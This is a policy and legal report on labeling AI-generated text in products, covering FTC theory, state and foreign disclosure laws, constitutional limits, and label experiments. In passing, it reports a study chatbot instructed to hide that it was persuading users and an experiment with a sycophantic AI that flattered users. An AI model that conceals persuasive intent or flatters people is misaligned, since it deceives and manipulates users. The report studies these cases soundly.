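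The same reasoning could apply to a shop that tells its summarizer to sound positive, because Inside Privacy describes the theory as covering "ideological or other objectives", which would include selling more rucksacks. But the FTC does not need a new theory if the summary hides common complaints, since that already misleads shoppers about the product. A shop's position is less certain if it only buys the summarizer. Arnold & Porter warn that a company that fine-tunes another firm's model for its own customers could face enforcement even if it cannot control many of the model's features.

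### Critics of the proposal

EPIC argues that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying state law, because a reasonable consumer expects companies to obey it. It also contends that discriminatory AI is likely to be an unfair practice, so the FTC would be pushing companies toward conduct that Section 5 prohibits. The first argument is strong for software that screens tenants or job applicants, where people expect lawful treatment. It is less convincing for a factual summary, since a reader can expect a company to follow the law and still expect the summary to match the article. EPIC cites a poll in which 75% of people supported making companies prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate, but supporting such a rule does not mean assuming that a given product follows it.

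Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, make a broader attack in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026). Besides raising constitutional objections, they argue that the FTC's theory fails as deception law. The FTC calls consumers' expectation of undistorted output "eminently reasonable" but cites no survey, study or complaint data, although it requires companies to substantiate their own claims. The FTC's footnotes quote one company selling a "truth-seeking" assistant and another selling a model trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". The groups infer that companies openly promise different things and that customers choose among them.

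They also object that the remedy would require a company to rebuild its product to match the FTC's reading of the claim or publish a disclaimer, whereas a company that makes a false claim normally has to stop making it. The groups prefer factual disclosures, such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model. Few shoppers would look at the system prompt behind a review summary, but one who read "mention no more than one complaint" there would learn more than from any general statement about objectives.

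The groups' doubts about accuracy apply less to some embedded AI elements than to chatbots. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that accuracy has no clear meaning for a language model's behavior as a whole, because many prompts have no single correct answer. But a regulator can compare a notification summary with the article it summarizes, or a review summary with the reviews, even if the two sides would still argue about emphasis.

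The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees with the FTC that a patchwork of state AI laws is a problem. In its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer want the agency to address state restraints on interstate commerce narrowly and to stay out of "algorithmic speech policing". They also question whether the FTC could prove that a system's ideological design deceives anyone. ICLE's *Geoffrey Manne and Ben Sperry Cited in R Street Comments* identifies the research on consumer expectations that they draw on. The objection therefore comes from both opponents and supporters of state AI regulation.

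In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), Sayyed, a former director of policy planning at the FTC, accepts that people who rely on AI for consequential decisions deserve to know if its designers gave it objectives materially different from those they would expect. He thinks that parts of the proposal rest on sound Section 5 principles but that others depart significantly from the agency's usual analysis.

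The FTC could prove a narrower deception case without showing what consumers generally expect from AI systems, which critics rightly say it has not done. If a company advertises neutral news summaries but internally instructs the model to favor one party, the FTC could cite the advertisement as the representation and the instructions as proof that it is false. The agency would not have to decide what accuracy means for every AI system, but it would still have to prove that the representation was material.

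The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) has no binding force. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), from the law firm BCLP, says a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give. The comment period closed on 31 July. The Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have finalized it since. Even without a final statement, the FTC can bring a case on the same theory under Section 5 and let a court decide.

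### Section 5 and the example screen

No FTC rule or guidance specifically requires an AI label on any of the six elements. The results in the table are inferences from applying the deception test to each element.

| Element | Is silence about AI deceptive? | What would make the case stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Search-box completion | Almost never | A company pays to have its name suggested |
| Suggested reply | Not in private email | A business implies personal attention that nobody gave |
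| News notification summary | Possibly, if it appears to be the newsroom's own headline | The summary changes the meaning of the story |
| Generated answer above search results | Possibly, if it looks like a quotation from a web page | An undisclosed payment affects a recommendation |
| Product review summary | Usually hard to prove | The text imitates one customer or hides complaints |
| Ranked list with a one-line reason | Rarely | Payment decides the order and the reason omits it |

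The news notification is the best candidate for a case about authorship alone. Before Apple added its notice, a summary under the BBC's name and logo could falsely imply that the BBC had written it. Apple could reply that users had turned the feature on and that a small symbol marked the summaries. The FTC would then have to show that a significant minority still misunderstood, and that knowing the truth would have changed what they did, for example by leading them to open the article before acting on the headline. The case would be reasonable but uncertain, since people do not usually buy anything because of a headline. The notice "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" removes most of the risk because it corrects the false impression where it arises.

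A generated search answer implies less about its author because it carries the search engine's name. The risk of deception would increase if a search engine removed the heading and showed generated text in the format it uses for passages copied from websites. Readers could then reasonably believe that the linked page contained those words. That belief might well be material if the answer concerned drug doses, because people may act on it thinking a hospital wrote it.

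## State and national laws that reach embedded AI output

Under Section 5, a shop may stay silent about AI unless its silence is deceptive. Several states and countries instead require a notice whenever certain facts are present, even if nobody was misled. Those facts vary widely between laws, so a company might have to give a notice for its review summary in Seoul and for its prices in New York, but for neither in San Francisco.

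| What triggers the duty | Law | Who must disclose | Form | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made images, video or audio | California's AI Transparency Act | Makers of publicly accessible generative AI systems | Hidden mark and a free tool that reads it | $5,000 per violation per day |
| AI-made content that may confuse the public | China's labeling measures | Online services that generate content | Visible notice, plus metadata in files | Depends on other laws |
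| Generative AI in a product or service | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Businesses that develop AI or build it into products | Advance notice, plus a label on the output | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| AI-written clinical messages | California's AB 3030 | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices | Disclaimer and directions for reaching a person | Ordinary licensing sanctions |
| AI conversation with a customer or client | Utah's AI disclosure law | Businesses and licensed professionals | An honest answer if asked, or a notice at the start | $2,500 fine per violation |
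| A price set with personal data | New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | Businesses that display the price | One prescribed sentence | $1,000 per violation |

The FTC argues that federal law overrides some state AI laws that make companies change the output itself. This argument is a smaller threat to the American rules in this table than to other state AI laws.

### The type of content

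The current version of California's AI Transparency Act, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1000* (2026), imposes duties for images, video and audio but not for written text. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) reads the earlier version in the same way. The Act's definition of a generative AI system is broader than its duties. It describes a system that can produce synthetic content "including text, images, video, and audio", which fits the models behind most of the example screen.

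The Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50, and California amended it on 30 September. The first version required providers of systems with more than a million monthly users to offer users a visible label for AI-made pictures and sound. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the amendment removed both the user threshold and the requirement to offer a visible label. Providers of any size must now embed a hidden mark that records the provider, the system, the content's date and whether AI created or altered the content. They must also offer a free tool that reads the mark. The legislature said it was concerned that visible and hidden information might conflict and damage trust.

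A Californian looking at an AI-made picture may therefore see no label unless somebody checks the mark. That should change for some content in January 2027, when large social networks and search engines must start detecting the marks and telling users what they find.

The Act could still cover written text if software reads it aloud. When a phone reads a notification summary in an AI-generated voice, the system has created audio, so its provider would probably have to mark that audio, even though the same words on the lock screen need no mark. A screen reader designed primarily for people with disabilities is exempt until 2029.

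China's labeling measures have covered text since 1 September 2025. In the English translation reproduced in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), Article 4 lets a service put the visible label at the beginning, middle or end of the text, beside it, or in the surrounding interface. A mandatory national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), sets the wording. A written notice must contain "AI" or the Chinese term for it, and a word meaning "generated" or "synthesized". Text can instead carry a small corner mark with the letters "AI". A notice in the interface must use the full wording and stay on display near the content or elsewhere on the screen, such as at the top or bottom.

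Some familiar labels would not meet these requirements if translated literally. Amazon's "AI-generated from the text of customer reviews" contains both required parts, but "AI Overview" and "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" do not. Adding a corner mark beside the text would fix this.

Yu Yonghe, an official at China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, explains the "AI" corner mark in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026). He writes that labels disturb people more when they read text than when they look at pictures, so the drafters modeled the mark on the small "TM" beside a trademark. The two letters also fit easily into a twelve-word notification. Unlike a sparkle icon, they name the technology, but a reader still has to work out whether AI wrote, edited or merely selected the text.

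China's measures require a visible label only for certain services, and refer to an earlier regulation on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for AI-generated media. Article 17 of that regulation, in the translation held by the legal database CYRILLA, covers services that may confuse the public, including "smart writing" that simulates a natural person. The national standard's list of typical cases ends with any other service that generates or significantly changes information, again only if it may confuse people.

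A suggested reply fits this description well because the software writes in the user's voice. The service would then put an "AI" label beside the suggestion, where the recipient never sees it. Article 9 allows a service to supply unlabeled text at a user's request if its user agreement spells out the user's labeling duties. The service must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Article 10 requires users to declare AI content that they publish through an online platform, so it probably doesn't cover private email.

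The two summaries and the generated search answer probably need labels too, because people can easily mistake who wrote them. China avoids the EU's problem with watermarking such short texts by relying on a visible label and leaving watermarks optional. It also requires a hidden label in a file's metadata, but a sentence on a screen usually has no file of its own.

The measures leave penalties to other laws. In April 2026 the regulator acted against the apps CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI for missing labels, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026). Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that a broader campaign had removed over 5.61 million items by September and that chatbot services had stepped up their labeling. The campaign's stated targets were false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar material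 and harm to minors, so missing labels on summaries of product reviews were a low priority.

Yu gives much larger figures, writing that major services added labels to more than 150 billion items in the first four months. In an official survey one month after the rules began, 76.4% of respondents said they had noticed more labels, and 60% said the labels were useful for identifying AI content. These answers concern labels in general, and Yu gives no separate result for text.

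### Generative AI inside the product

South Korea's AI Basic Act covers more of the example screen than any other law in the table. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) says the law imposes duties on two groups of businesses, those that develop AI and those that build it into their products or services. Neither group matches the EU's "provider" or "deployer". A Korean shop that buys a review summarizer and puts it on its website would probably belong to the second group, so it could not leave disclosure to the supplier.

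The Act requires a business to tell users in advance that its product uses generative AI. It separately requires the business to label the output, including text, as AI-generated.

According to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, a business can meet the first duty by giving advance notice in its terms of use, in its contract or on the screen. One sentence in a phone maker's terms could therefore cover suggested replies and notification summaries, though few owners would read it.

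A label must accompany the output, but for ordinary text the implementing decree allows either a label that people can perceive or a machine-readable one. A business that uses a machine-readable label must also tell users at least once, in words or speech, that AI generated the output. The rules are stricter for deepfakes, which need a label that users can clearly recognize.

A business may be exempt from both duties if its use of AI is apparent. In a separate summary, Shin & Kim note that the product's name, words on the screen or the output itself can make it apparent. A feature called "AI Overview" has a good claim to the exception, while a paragraph headed "Customers say" would need another sign that AI was used. The Korean test looks easier to pass than the European Commission's, which allows an exception for obvious AI only when almost no doubt is left. The Act also exempts AI that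 a business uses solely for internal purposes.

A business that fails to give the advance notice can be fined up to 30 million won. If a label is missing, the government first orders a correction and can fine a business that ignores the order. APAA (2026), an association of Asian patent attorneys, reports that the Act took effect on 22 January 2026 with a one-year grace period. Companies have therefore faced little risk of penalties so far.

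### Clinics and customer conversations

California's AB 3030 is much narrower, but it applies to text. Since January 2025, hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health have had to include a disclaimer. In a letter or email, the disclaimer must appear prominently at the beginning, and in a continuing online chat it must stay visible throughout. The message must also explain how to reach a human. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments, bills or other administrative matters.

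The law does not apply to a message that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed. Suppose a clinic's software suggests the reply "Your potassium is slightly low, please repeat the test in two weeks". The clinic can send it without a disclaimer if a licensed nurse has read and reviewed it, but not if only an unlicensed receptionist has, however carefully.

The exemption depends on whether a clinician reviewed the draft before it was sent, which the patient cannot see. A doctor who approves forty drafts in two minutes has not reviewed them in any ordinary sense, but the messages look the same as ones that were reviewed carefully. The law sets no minimum review time and requires no record of the review. The clinic's software might still log how long each draft was open, and an investigator could ask for that log. Experiments on AI-drafted patient messages can show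 how patients react to the disclaimer, but not how often clinicians use the exemption properly.

The state bodies that license facilities and doctors enforce AB 3030 through their existing powers. It has no schedule of fines of its own.

Utah passed its AI disclosure law in 2024 and narrowed it in 2025. In a consumer transaction, a business has to disclose that the customer is dealing with AI only if the customer clearly asks. Members of licensed occupations, such as doctors and accountants, must disclose it at the start of a high-risk interaction even if no one asks, for example when an AI system collects a client's health data and gives personal medical advice. A business is safe from penalties if the system itself makes clear, at the start and throughout, that it is AI.

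Utah's law probably reaches none of the six elements. Its definition of generative AI covers only systems designed to simulate human conversation with little or no human oversight, and a shopper can't ask a review summary whether it is human. The law would cover a shop assistant that answers follow-up questions about the reviews. Another provision, which matters more for the review summary, prevents a business accused of breaking Utah's consumer protection law from defending itself by blaming generative AI for the false statement.

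The state can fine a business up to $2,500 per violation. The 2025 amendments set the law to expire on 1 July 2027.

### How a price was set

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act covers prices that a business sets with an algorithm and the customer's personal data. A simple formula can count as an algorithm, so the Act can apply where no AI is involved. The business must show this exact sentence clearly and conspicuously near the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, *WLF Asks Second Circuit to Strike Down Algorithm-Phobic New York Disclaimer Law*, 2026).

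On the example screen, this law could apply only to the ranked list. If the app moves a $90 rucksack to first place because the user bought hiking boots, it doesn't have to show a notice, because the data changed the rucksack's position but not its price. If the app uses the boot purchase to offer that user the rucksack for $80, or uses another user's data to charge them $100, it must show that user the sentence. Neither user learns which data the app used or whether it raised or lowered the price.

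The Act exempts insurers and many financial companies, discounts for existing subscribers, and ride fares that use location only to calculate distance and time. The attorney general enforces the Act but must first send a warning and allow time to correct the problem. A court can then impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. The Act has applied since November 2025.

### The constitutional limit on compelled notices

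The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits a government's power to make people speak, including by requiring labels, as well as its power to silence them. For advertising and other commercial speech, however, courts often apply a lenient test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case.

In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel, a lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld Ohio's requirement that he disclose the costs. Under the Zauderer test, a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it offers if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. If the test does not apply, the state usually has to show that the rule directly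 advances a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. This standard is much harder to meet because it requires evidence that the notice works.

The National Retail Federation, the trade group for American retailers, challenged New York's pricing notice in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025). It argued that stores use purchase histories, shopping carts and zip codes to save customers money, and that the state was forcing them to attach a "misleading and ominous warning" to the resulting prices.

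Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case in October 2025, as Stempel reported for Reuters. According to passages of the ruling in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), he considered the notice factual because the duty arises only when a store has set a price with an algorithm and personal data, so the notice is true whenever the law requires it. The retailers argued that a literally true statement can mislead, and cited a decision by a federal appeals court in California about a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate. Rakoff answered that even if New York courts followed that decision, the retailers had not plausibly alleged that this notice was misleading.

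He was right that the sentence is literally true, but the retailers have a point about its effect. A shopper who sees it in capital letters beside a $10 discount may well conclude that the store is overcharging her. The FTC would call a company's advertisement deceptive if it used true words to create a false impression. The store can reduce the problem by adding "You save $10 with this offer", because the Act requires one sentence and does not forbid others.

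Rakoff dismissed the case before either side had presented evidence on how shoppers understand the notice. The National Retail Federation argues in its *NRF v. James Appellants brief and special appendix* (2026) that the Zauderer test should not apply and that it was too early to choose any test. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, supports the retailers and compares the notice to cigarette warnings. The New York Attorney General defends the ruling in the *Brief for Appellee* (2026). EPIC (2026) backs the state, arguing that companies use personal data to find the highest price each individual would pay. The appeals court, the Second Circuit, does not appear to have ruled yet.

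An "AI-generated" label on a shop's review summary should pass the Zauderer test more easily than the pricing notice, because it is factual, concerns the shop's own page and is less accusatory. A compulsory warning that the summary "may be wrong" is harder to classify. The warning is true of nearly all AI text, but a shop whose summaries are nearly always accurate could argue that it misleads people about those summaries.

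The test may not apply to a news summary or a search answer about history, because neither proposes a sale. A state that wanted to require labels on them might have to meet the harder test, or an even stricter one. American lawmakers' constitutional case for requiring labels is therefore strongest for the shopping elements of the example screen, although a mistake about the authorship of a news summary has already caused a public dispute.

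The length of a required disclosure also matters. In a 2018 case about notices at pregnancy centers, the Supreme Court objected that a center with a two-word billboard might have to surround it with a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages. New York's eleven-word sentence takes up little space on a product page. But a sentence that long would nearly double the length of a twelve-word notification summary, and a phone maker could reasonably call that unduly burdensome. A two-letter mark like China's would be much easier to defend.

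### One screen, different countries

The results below apply the Chinese, Korean, Californian and New York rules to the example screen. They are inferences from the statutes and official rules, and no regulator has confirmed any of them.

| Element | China | South Korea | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-box completion | Probably no label | Notice and label only if generative AI writes it | No | No |
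| Suggested reply | Probably a label beside the suggestion | Notice and label | Only clinical messages that no licensed provider reviewed | No |
| News notification summary | Probably a label | Notice and label | Only a hidden mark if an AI voice reads it aloud | No |
| Generated answer above search results | Probably a label | Notice and label, unless the AI is apparent | Hidden mark on AI-made images, none on text | No |
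| Product review summary | Probably a label | Notice and label, unless the AI is apparent | No | No |
| Ranked list with a one-line reason | Not for the ranking; possibly for the reason | Not for the ranking; for the reason if generative AI wrote it | No | Only beside a personalized price |

China covers ranking in separate rules on recommendation algorithms. Since March 2022, those rules have required services to tell users that an algorithm is choosing items for them and to publish the algorithm's basic principles. They resemble the EU's ranking duties, which also don't require a reason beside each item.

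An AI-generated summary can remove a disclosure that state law requires. Suppose a California clinic sends an AI-written message about a blood test and puts the disclaimer at the beginning, as AB 3030 requires. The patient's phone then shortens the message to "Potassium slightly low; repeat test in two weeks", omitting the disclaimer and the directions for reaching a human. The clinic has complied, and AB 3030 places no duty on the phone's maker. If the patient reads only the lock screen, a notice such as "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" would show that software shortened the message, but not that software wrote the original.

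## What labels do to belief, trust and persuasion

Lawmakers who require an origin label usually expect it to change how people treat the text beside it. Researchers test this by showing the same text to two randomly assigned groups, but labeling it for only one. They can then attribute any difference too large to be chance to the label. Most of these experiments use headlines, political messages or health advice, and they measure several outcomes that are easy to confuse.

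Belief is how accurate a reader thinks the text is. Trust here is the reader's judgment of whoever is responsible for the text, such as how honest or competent a sender seems. Persuasion is how far the text changes the reader's own opinion. Suppose a search engine gives an answer on whether cities should cap rents and labels it as AI-generated. One reader trusts the company less for leaving the job to software, but still believes the figures and comes to favor a cap. Another doubts the figures but is persuaded by an argument whose strength doesn't depend on who wrote it.

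In real experiments too, disclosure can change one of these outcomes without changing the others. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people who learned that AI had written some advice rated its source as less competent. They didn't rate the advice itself any lower, and they were just as willing to use it or pass it on. Whether disclosure appears harmful therefore depends on which of these outcomes a researcher measures.

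### Belief in labeled text and pictures

The best-known experiments on belief are a few years old. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed 1,976 Americans 16 news headlines in the style of Facebook posts. Half the stories were true and half false. Journalists or other people had written half the headlines, and ChatGPT had written the rest from the full articles. The label read "Article generated by Artificial Intelligence".

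Labeling ChatGPT's headlines as AI-generated lowered their perceived accuracy by 0.21 points on a six-point scale. Willingness to share them fell by 0.12 points, which could be chance. Ratings of human-written headlines fell about as much with the same label. Overall, the AI label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for a label saying that the headline was false, so readers did not treat "AI-generated" as the same as "false".

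Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the human-written ones. The label therefore did little more than cancel an advantage that ChatGPT's style had given its versions.

Altay and Gilardi looked for the reason in a second experiment, with 3,003 people in the United States and Britain. A label with no explanation lowered perceived accuracy by 0.12 points. The label had no detectable effect on people who had read that AI only polished a journalist's article, or that it wrote a first draft from a journalist's sources. The effect on people who had read that AI chose the topic and wrote everything was about the same as with no explanation. Readers apparently assume that no human was involved when a label doesn't explain what the AI did.

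That assumption is roughly right for a product review summary, since nobody at the shop reads each one, but wrong for a news notification summary, where software wrote the sentence and a journalist reported the story. The label "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" limits the AI's role to summarizing. A plain "AI-generated" could lead readers to doubt the reporting as well.

The texts closest in length to a search answer or review summary come from a German study, *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026). In it, 774 adults each read one of three short texts about nutrition. For about half of them, a line below the text read "Note: This text was written by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence." Average trustworthiness, meaning how honest and credible the text seemed, was 5.21 out of 7 with the note and 5.38 without it. The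 difference is about a seventh of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers vary) and narrowly missed statistical significance. The note made even less difference to people's intention to follow the advice.

Most readers missed the note. Of the 383 people who saw it, 159 remembered that the text gave a source, and 135 of those correctly named ChatGPT or AI. The average may therefore understate the label's effect on those who noticed it. König and colleagues found no significant difference in trustworthiness ratings between people who noticed the note and everyone else. But that comparison is weaker than the main one because noticing was not randomly assigned, and better-educated participants and those who knew more about nutrition were more likely to notice the note.

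Labels on AI-made images have a similarly small effect on belief. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans, using real social media posts whose AI-made images had misled people. In the first, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, which means that about 56% of people who saw no label believed the claim more than the average person who saw one. The label had no significant effect in either experiment on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. People share things for reasons other than accuracy, such as amusement, so a small loss of belief may not matter to them.

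### General distrust and better discrimination

A label that lowers readers' belief in a text helps them only if they doubt the inaccurate sentences. It could make them slightly more doubtful of everything (general distrust), or it could help them tell accurate text from inaccurate text (better discrimination). Either effect could lower average belief, so the average alone cannot distinguish them.

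Suppose a phone shows 100 notification summaries, 90 accurate and 10 wrong. With no label, the owner believes 80% of the accurate ones and half of the wrong ones. One kind of label lowers both rates by ten percentage points. Another doesn't change belief in the accurate summaries but cuts belief in the wrong ones to 20%.

| | Accurate summaries believed (of 90) | Wrong summaries believed (of 10) | Correct judgments (of 100) |
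|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 72 | 5 | 77 |
| Label that causes general distrust | 63 | 4 | 69 |
| Label that improves discrimination | 72 | 2 | 80 |

By distrusting the whole summary, the owner avoids one false belief but misses nine true ones. That could still be worthwhile if a single error could do serious harm, as with a drug dose, or if the owner opened the article whenever in doubt. Otherwise, lowering belief equally in true and false claims improves a reader's judgment only when more than half of the labeled text is wrong. AI summaries in commercial products are rarely that bad. Xu and colleagues, for example, checked AI Overviews and found that only 11% of claims were unsupported.

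The headline experiments show general distrust, since the label lowered belief in true and false headlines by similar amounts. Participants were already fairly good at telling the two apart without labels, rating true headlines 1.32 points above false ones, and the label did not noticeably widen that gap. This is unsurprising, because the label had the same wording on true and false headlines and so gave no hint about which was which. Participants could have done better only by reading the headlines more carefully, and headlines contain little information to judge by.

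Labels can also make people worse at telling accurate content from misleading content. In China in 2024, 433 people rated eight short science posts, half of them accurate and half misleading, some with a red notice saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". On a five-point scale, the notice lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by about 0.2 points and raised that of the misleading ones by about 0.7, which eliminated the difference in credibility between them. Perhaps people who think of software as objective took the notice as a recommendation. The study used only eight posts, and the researchers had chosen misleading ones that most people found unconvincing, so those ratings had plenty of room to rise. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that labels always make people warier.

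Many other experiments cannot address the question. Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading posts, so any loss of belief looked like an improvement. König and colleagues had a nutrition scientist check that their texts were correct, so readers who believed them less because of a label would have been mistaken.

### Persuasion

Labels have even less effect on persuasion. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,601 Americans about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, before and after they read an AI-written message supporting it. One group saw the message labeled as "information generated by an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", a second was told that a human policy expert had written it, and a third saw it labeled only as "information".

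The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.73 points less persuasion to 1.96 points more. Even at the low end of that range, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the messages' effect. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the messages were or whether they would share them.

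The label gave people new information. Among those who saw no label, only 31% thought AI had written the message and 39% thought a human had, while 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed the label. The message still persuaded people who knew AI had written it.

The finding on accuracy is compatible with the headline experiments, despite the apparent conflict. Gallegos and colleagues chose a sample size to detect differences of about 3 points, so they could easily have missed a fall as small as the one for headlines. Their readers also had a whole argument to judge, whereas someone reading a headline has little information besides the label. The label also described the AI as an expert, which is more flattering than anything on the example screen.

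Some earlier studies found that labels weaken arguments, but they often measured how persuasive people judged an argument to be rather than whether it changed their minds. In one study described in the survey of persuasion research, people judged arguments labeled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as human-written. But someone can call an argument weak because of who wrote it and still be persuaded by it, so change of mind is the better measure for a regulator worried about influence.

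*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested the EU's own label design in the week before Article 50 took effect. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" notice displayed throughout. The researchers could rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Nearly everyone who saw the notice remembered it, but at least 98% of every group, labeled or not, already knew they were talking to AI.

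A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide that it was trying to persuade. Persuasion in that group fell by about half, to 6.3 points. Showing the instructions resembles the disclosure of system prompts that Public Knowledge and its allies favor. Participants had to read a card and then chat for at least two rounds, so the result may not apply to a line of small print.

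Warnings also affected trust more than influence in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,610 people and an AI system that flattered its users. A basic AI disclosure did not change participants' opinions of the system. Explicit warnings about flattery lowered trust in it by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had little effect on how far its advice swayed people. A company could therefore truthfully report that its warning made users more skeptical, even if they followed the advice about as much as before.

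### The trust cost of disclosure

Disclosing AI use often lowers trust. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and disclosure lowered trust in every experiment, according to Ober (2025) in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, an account from their university. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

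Trust still fell when the disclosure was gentler, saying that AI had been used only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the result. This looks inconsistent with the second headline experiment, in which a modest description of AI's role made the label harmless. The most likely explanation is that the two studies measured different things. A reader has no reason to mind that software polished a headline when judging whether it is true, but a client deciding whether to trust a designer may mind even a small shortcut. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes research by Rae that found this split within a single study. After learning that a writer had used AI, people trusted the quality of the text just as much, but they considered the writer less qualified and thought less effort had gone into the text.

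According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduced trust whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and that trust fell further when somebody else revealed it. A cautious company should therefore disclose if it expects to be caught. But a company is unlikely to be caught over a forty-word summary, which is too short to carry a reliable watermark, so it has a commercial incentive to keep quiet unless the law requires disclosure.

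The loss of trust probably varies a good deal across the example screen. The professor and the designer had used software for work that others expected them to do themselves. No shopper expects an Amazon employee to read a thousand reviews and write a paragraph about them, so the label under "Customers say" reveals no shortcut. A friend's email is much closer to the designer's case.

The same is true of a message from a doctor, though the measured negative effect of labelling is small there. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system. Each read imaginary exchanges about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer. Doctors or AI wrote the replies, which were attributed to AI, the doctor or nobody,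 in every combination.

Respondents preferred the replies that AI had actually written, by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale. Naming AI as the author lowered satisfaction by 0.09 points compared with naming nobody, and by 0.13 compared with naming the doctor. Overall, 78% were satisfied with replies that named AI, compared with 81% for those that named nobody. The drop was no larger for replies about a possible cancer than for replies about a refill.

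The two effects did not depend on each other, so they can be added, and a labeled AI reply would score about 0.21 points higher than an unlabeled reply written by a doctor. A Californian clinic should therefore lose little patient satisfaction by including the disclaimer that AB 3030 requires. But the patients were imagining the exchange, and doctors had checked the AI replies for accuracy. A better reason to require disclosure is that it might help patients notice wrong answers, but Cavalier and colleagues did not test this.

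### Suspicion without a label

The recipient of a suggested reply sees no label and can only guess whether software suggested it. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) studied such guesses in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, in which 219 pairs of strangers discussed a policy issue in a messaging app. They randomly gave some participants access to Google's short suggested replies, and nobody could see whether their partner had them.

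The more people thought their partner was using suggestions, the less cooperative and more domineering they found that partner, and the less close they felt. This is only a correlation, and someone who found a partner cold may have concluded afterwards that a machine was writing.

Random assignment allows a causal estimate for actual use, and that effect was the opposite. Partners who used more suggestions because they had access to them came across as more cooperative and closer, probably because Google's suggestions tend to be cheerful. The guesses about use were also poor, with a correlation to actual use of 0.22, where 1 would be perfect.

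With a label inside the message, recipients would know whether the sender used AI suggestions instead of guessing. People who write their own emails in a stiff style might then attract less suspicion. People who do use suggestions would probably lose some of the goodwill they now gain, if the results on professors and designers also apply to friends. Neither effect is certain, because Hohenstein and colleagues didn't show anyone a label. The replies in their app were also only a few words long. A recipient would find one of Gmail's personalized drafts harder to detect and might resent it more.

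### From headlines and messages to the example screen

There is still little research on labels, even for news. *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, a systematic review published in 2026, found only ten studies of AI disclosure in journalism, and few of them isolated the effect of the disclosure itself. Any single average effect for labels would therefore be unreliable, and applying the results to labels on a phone takes some judgment.

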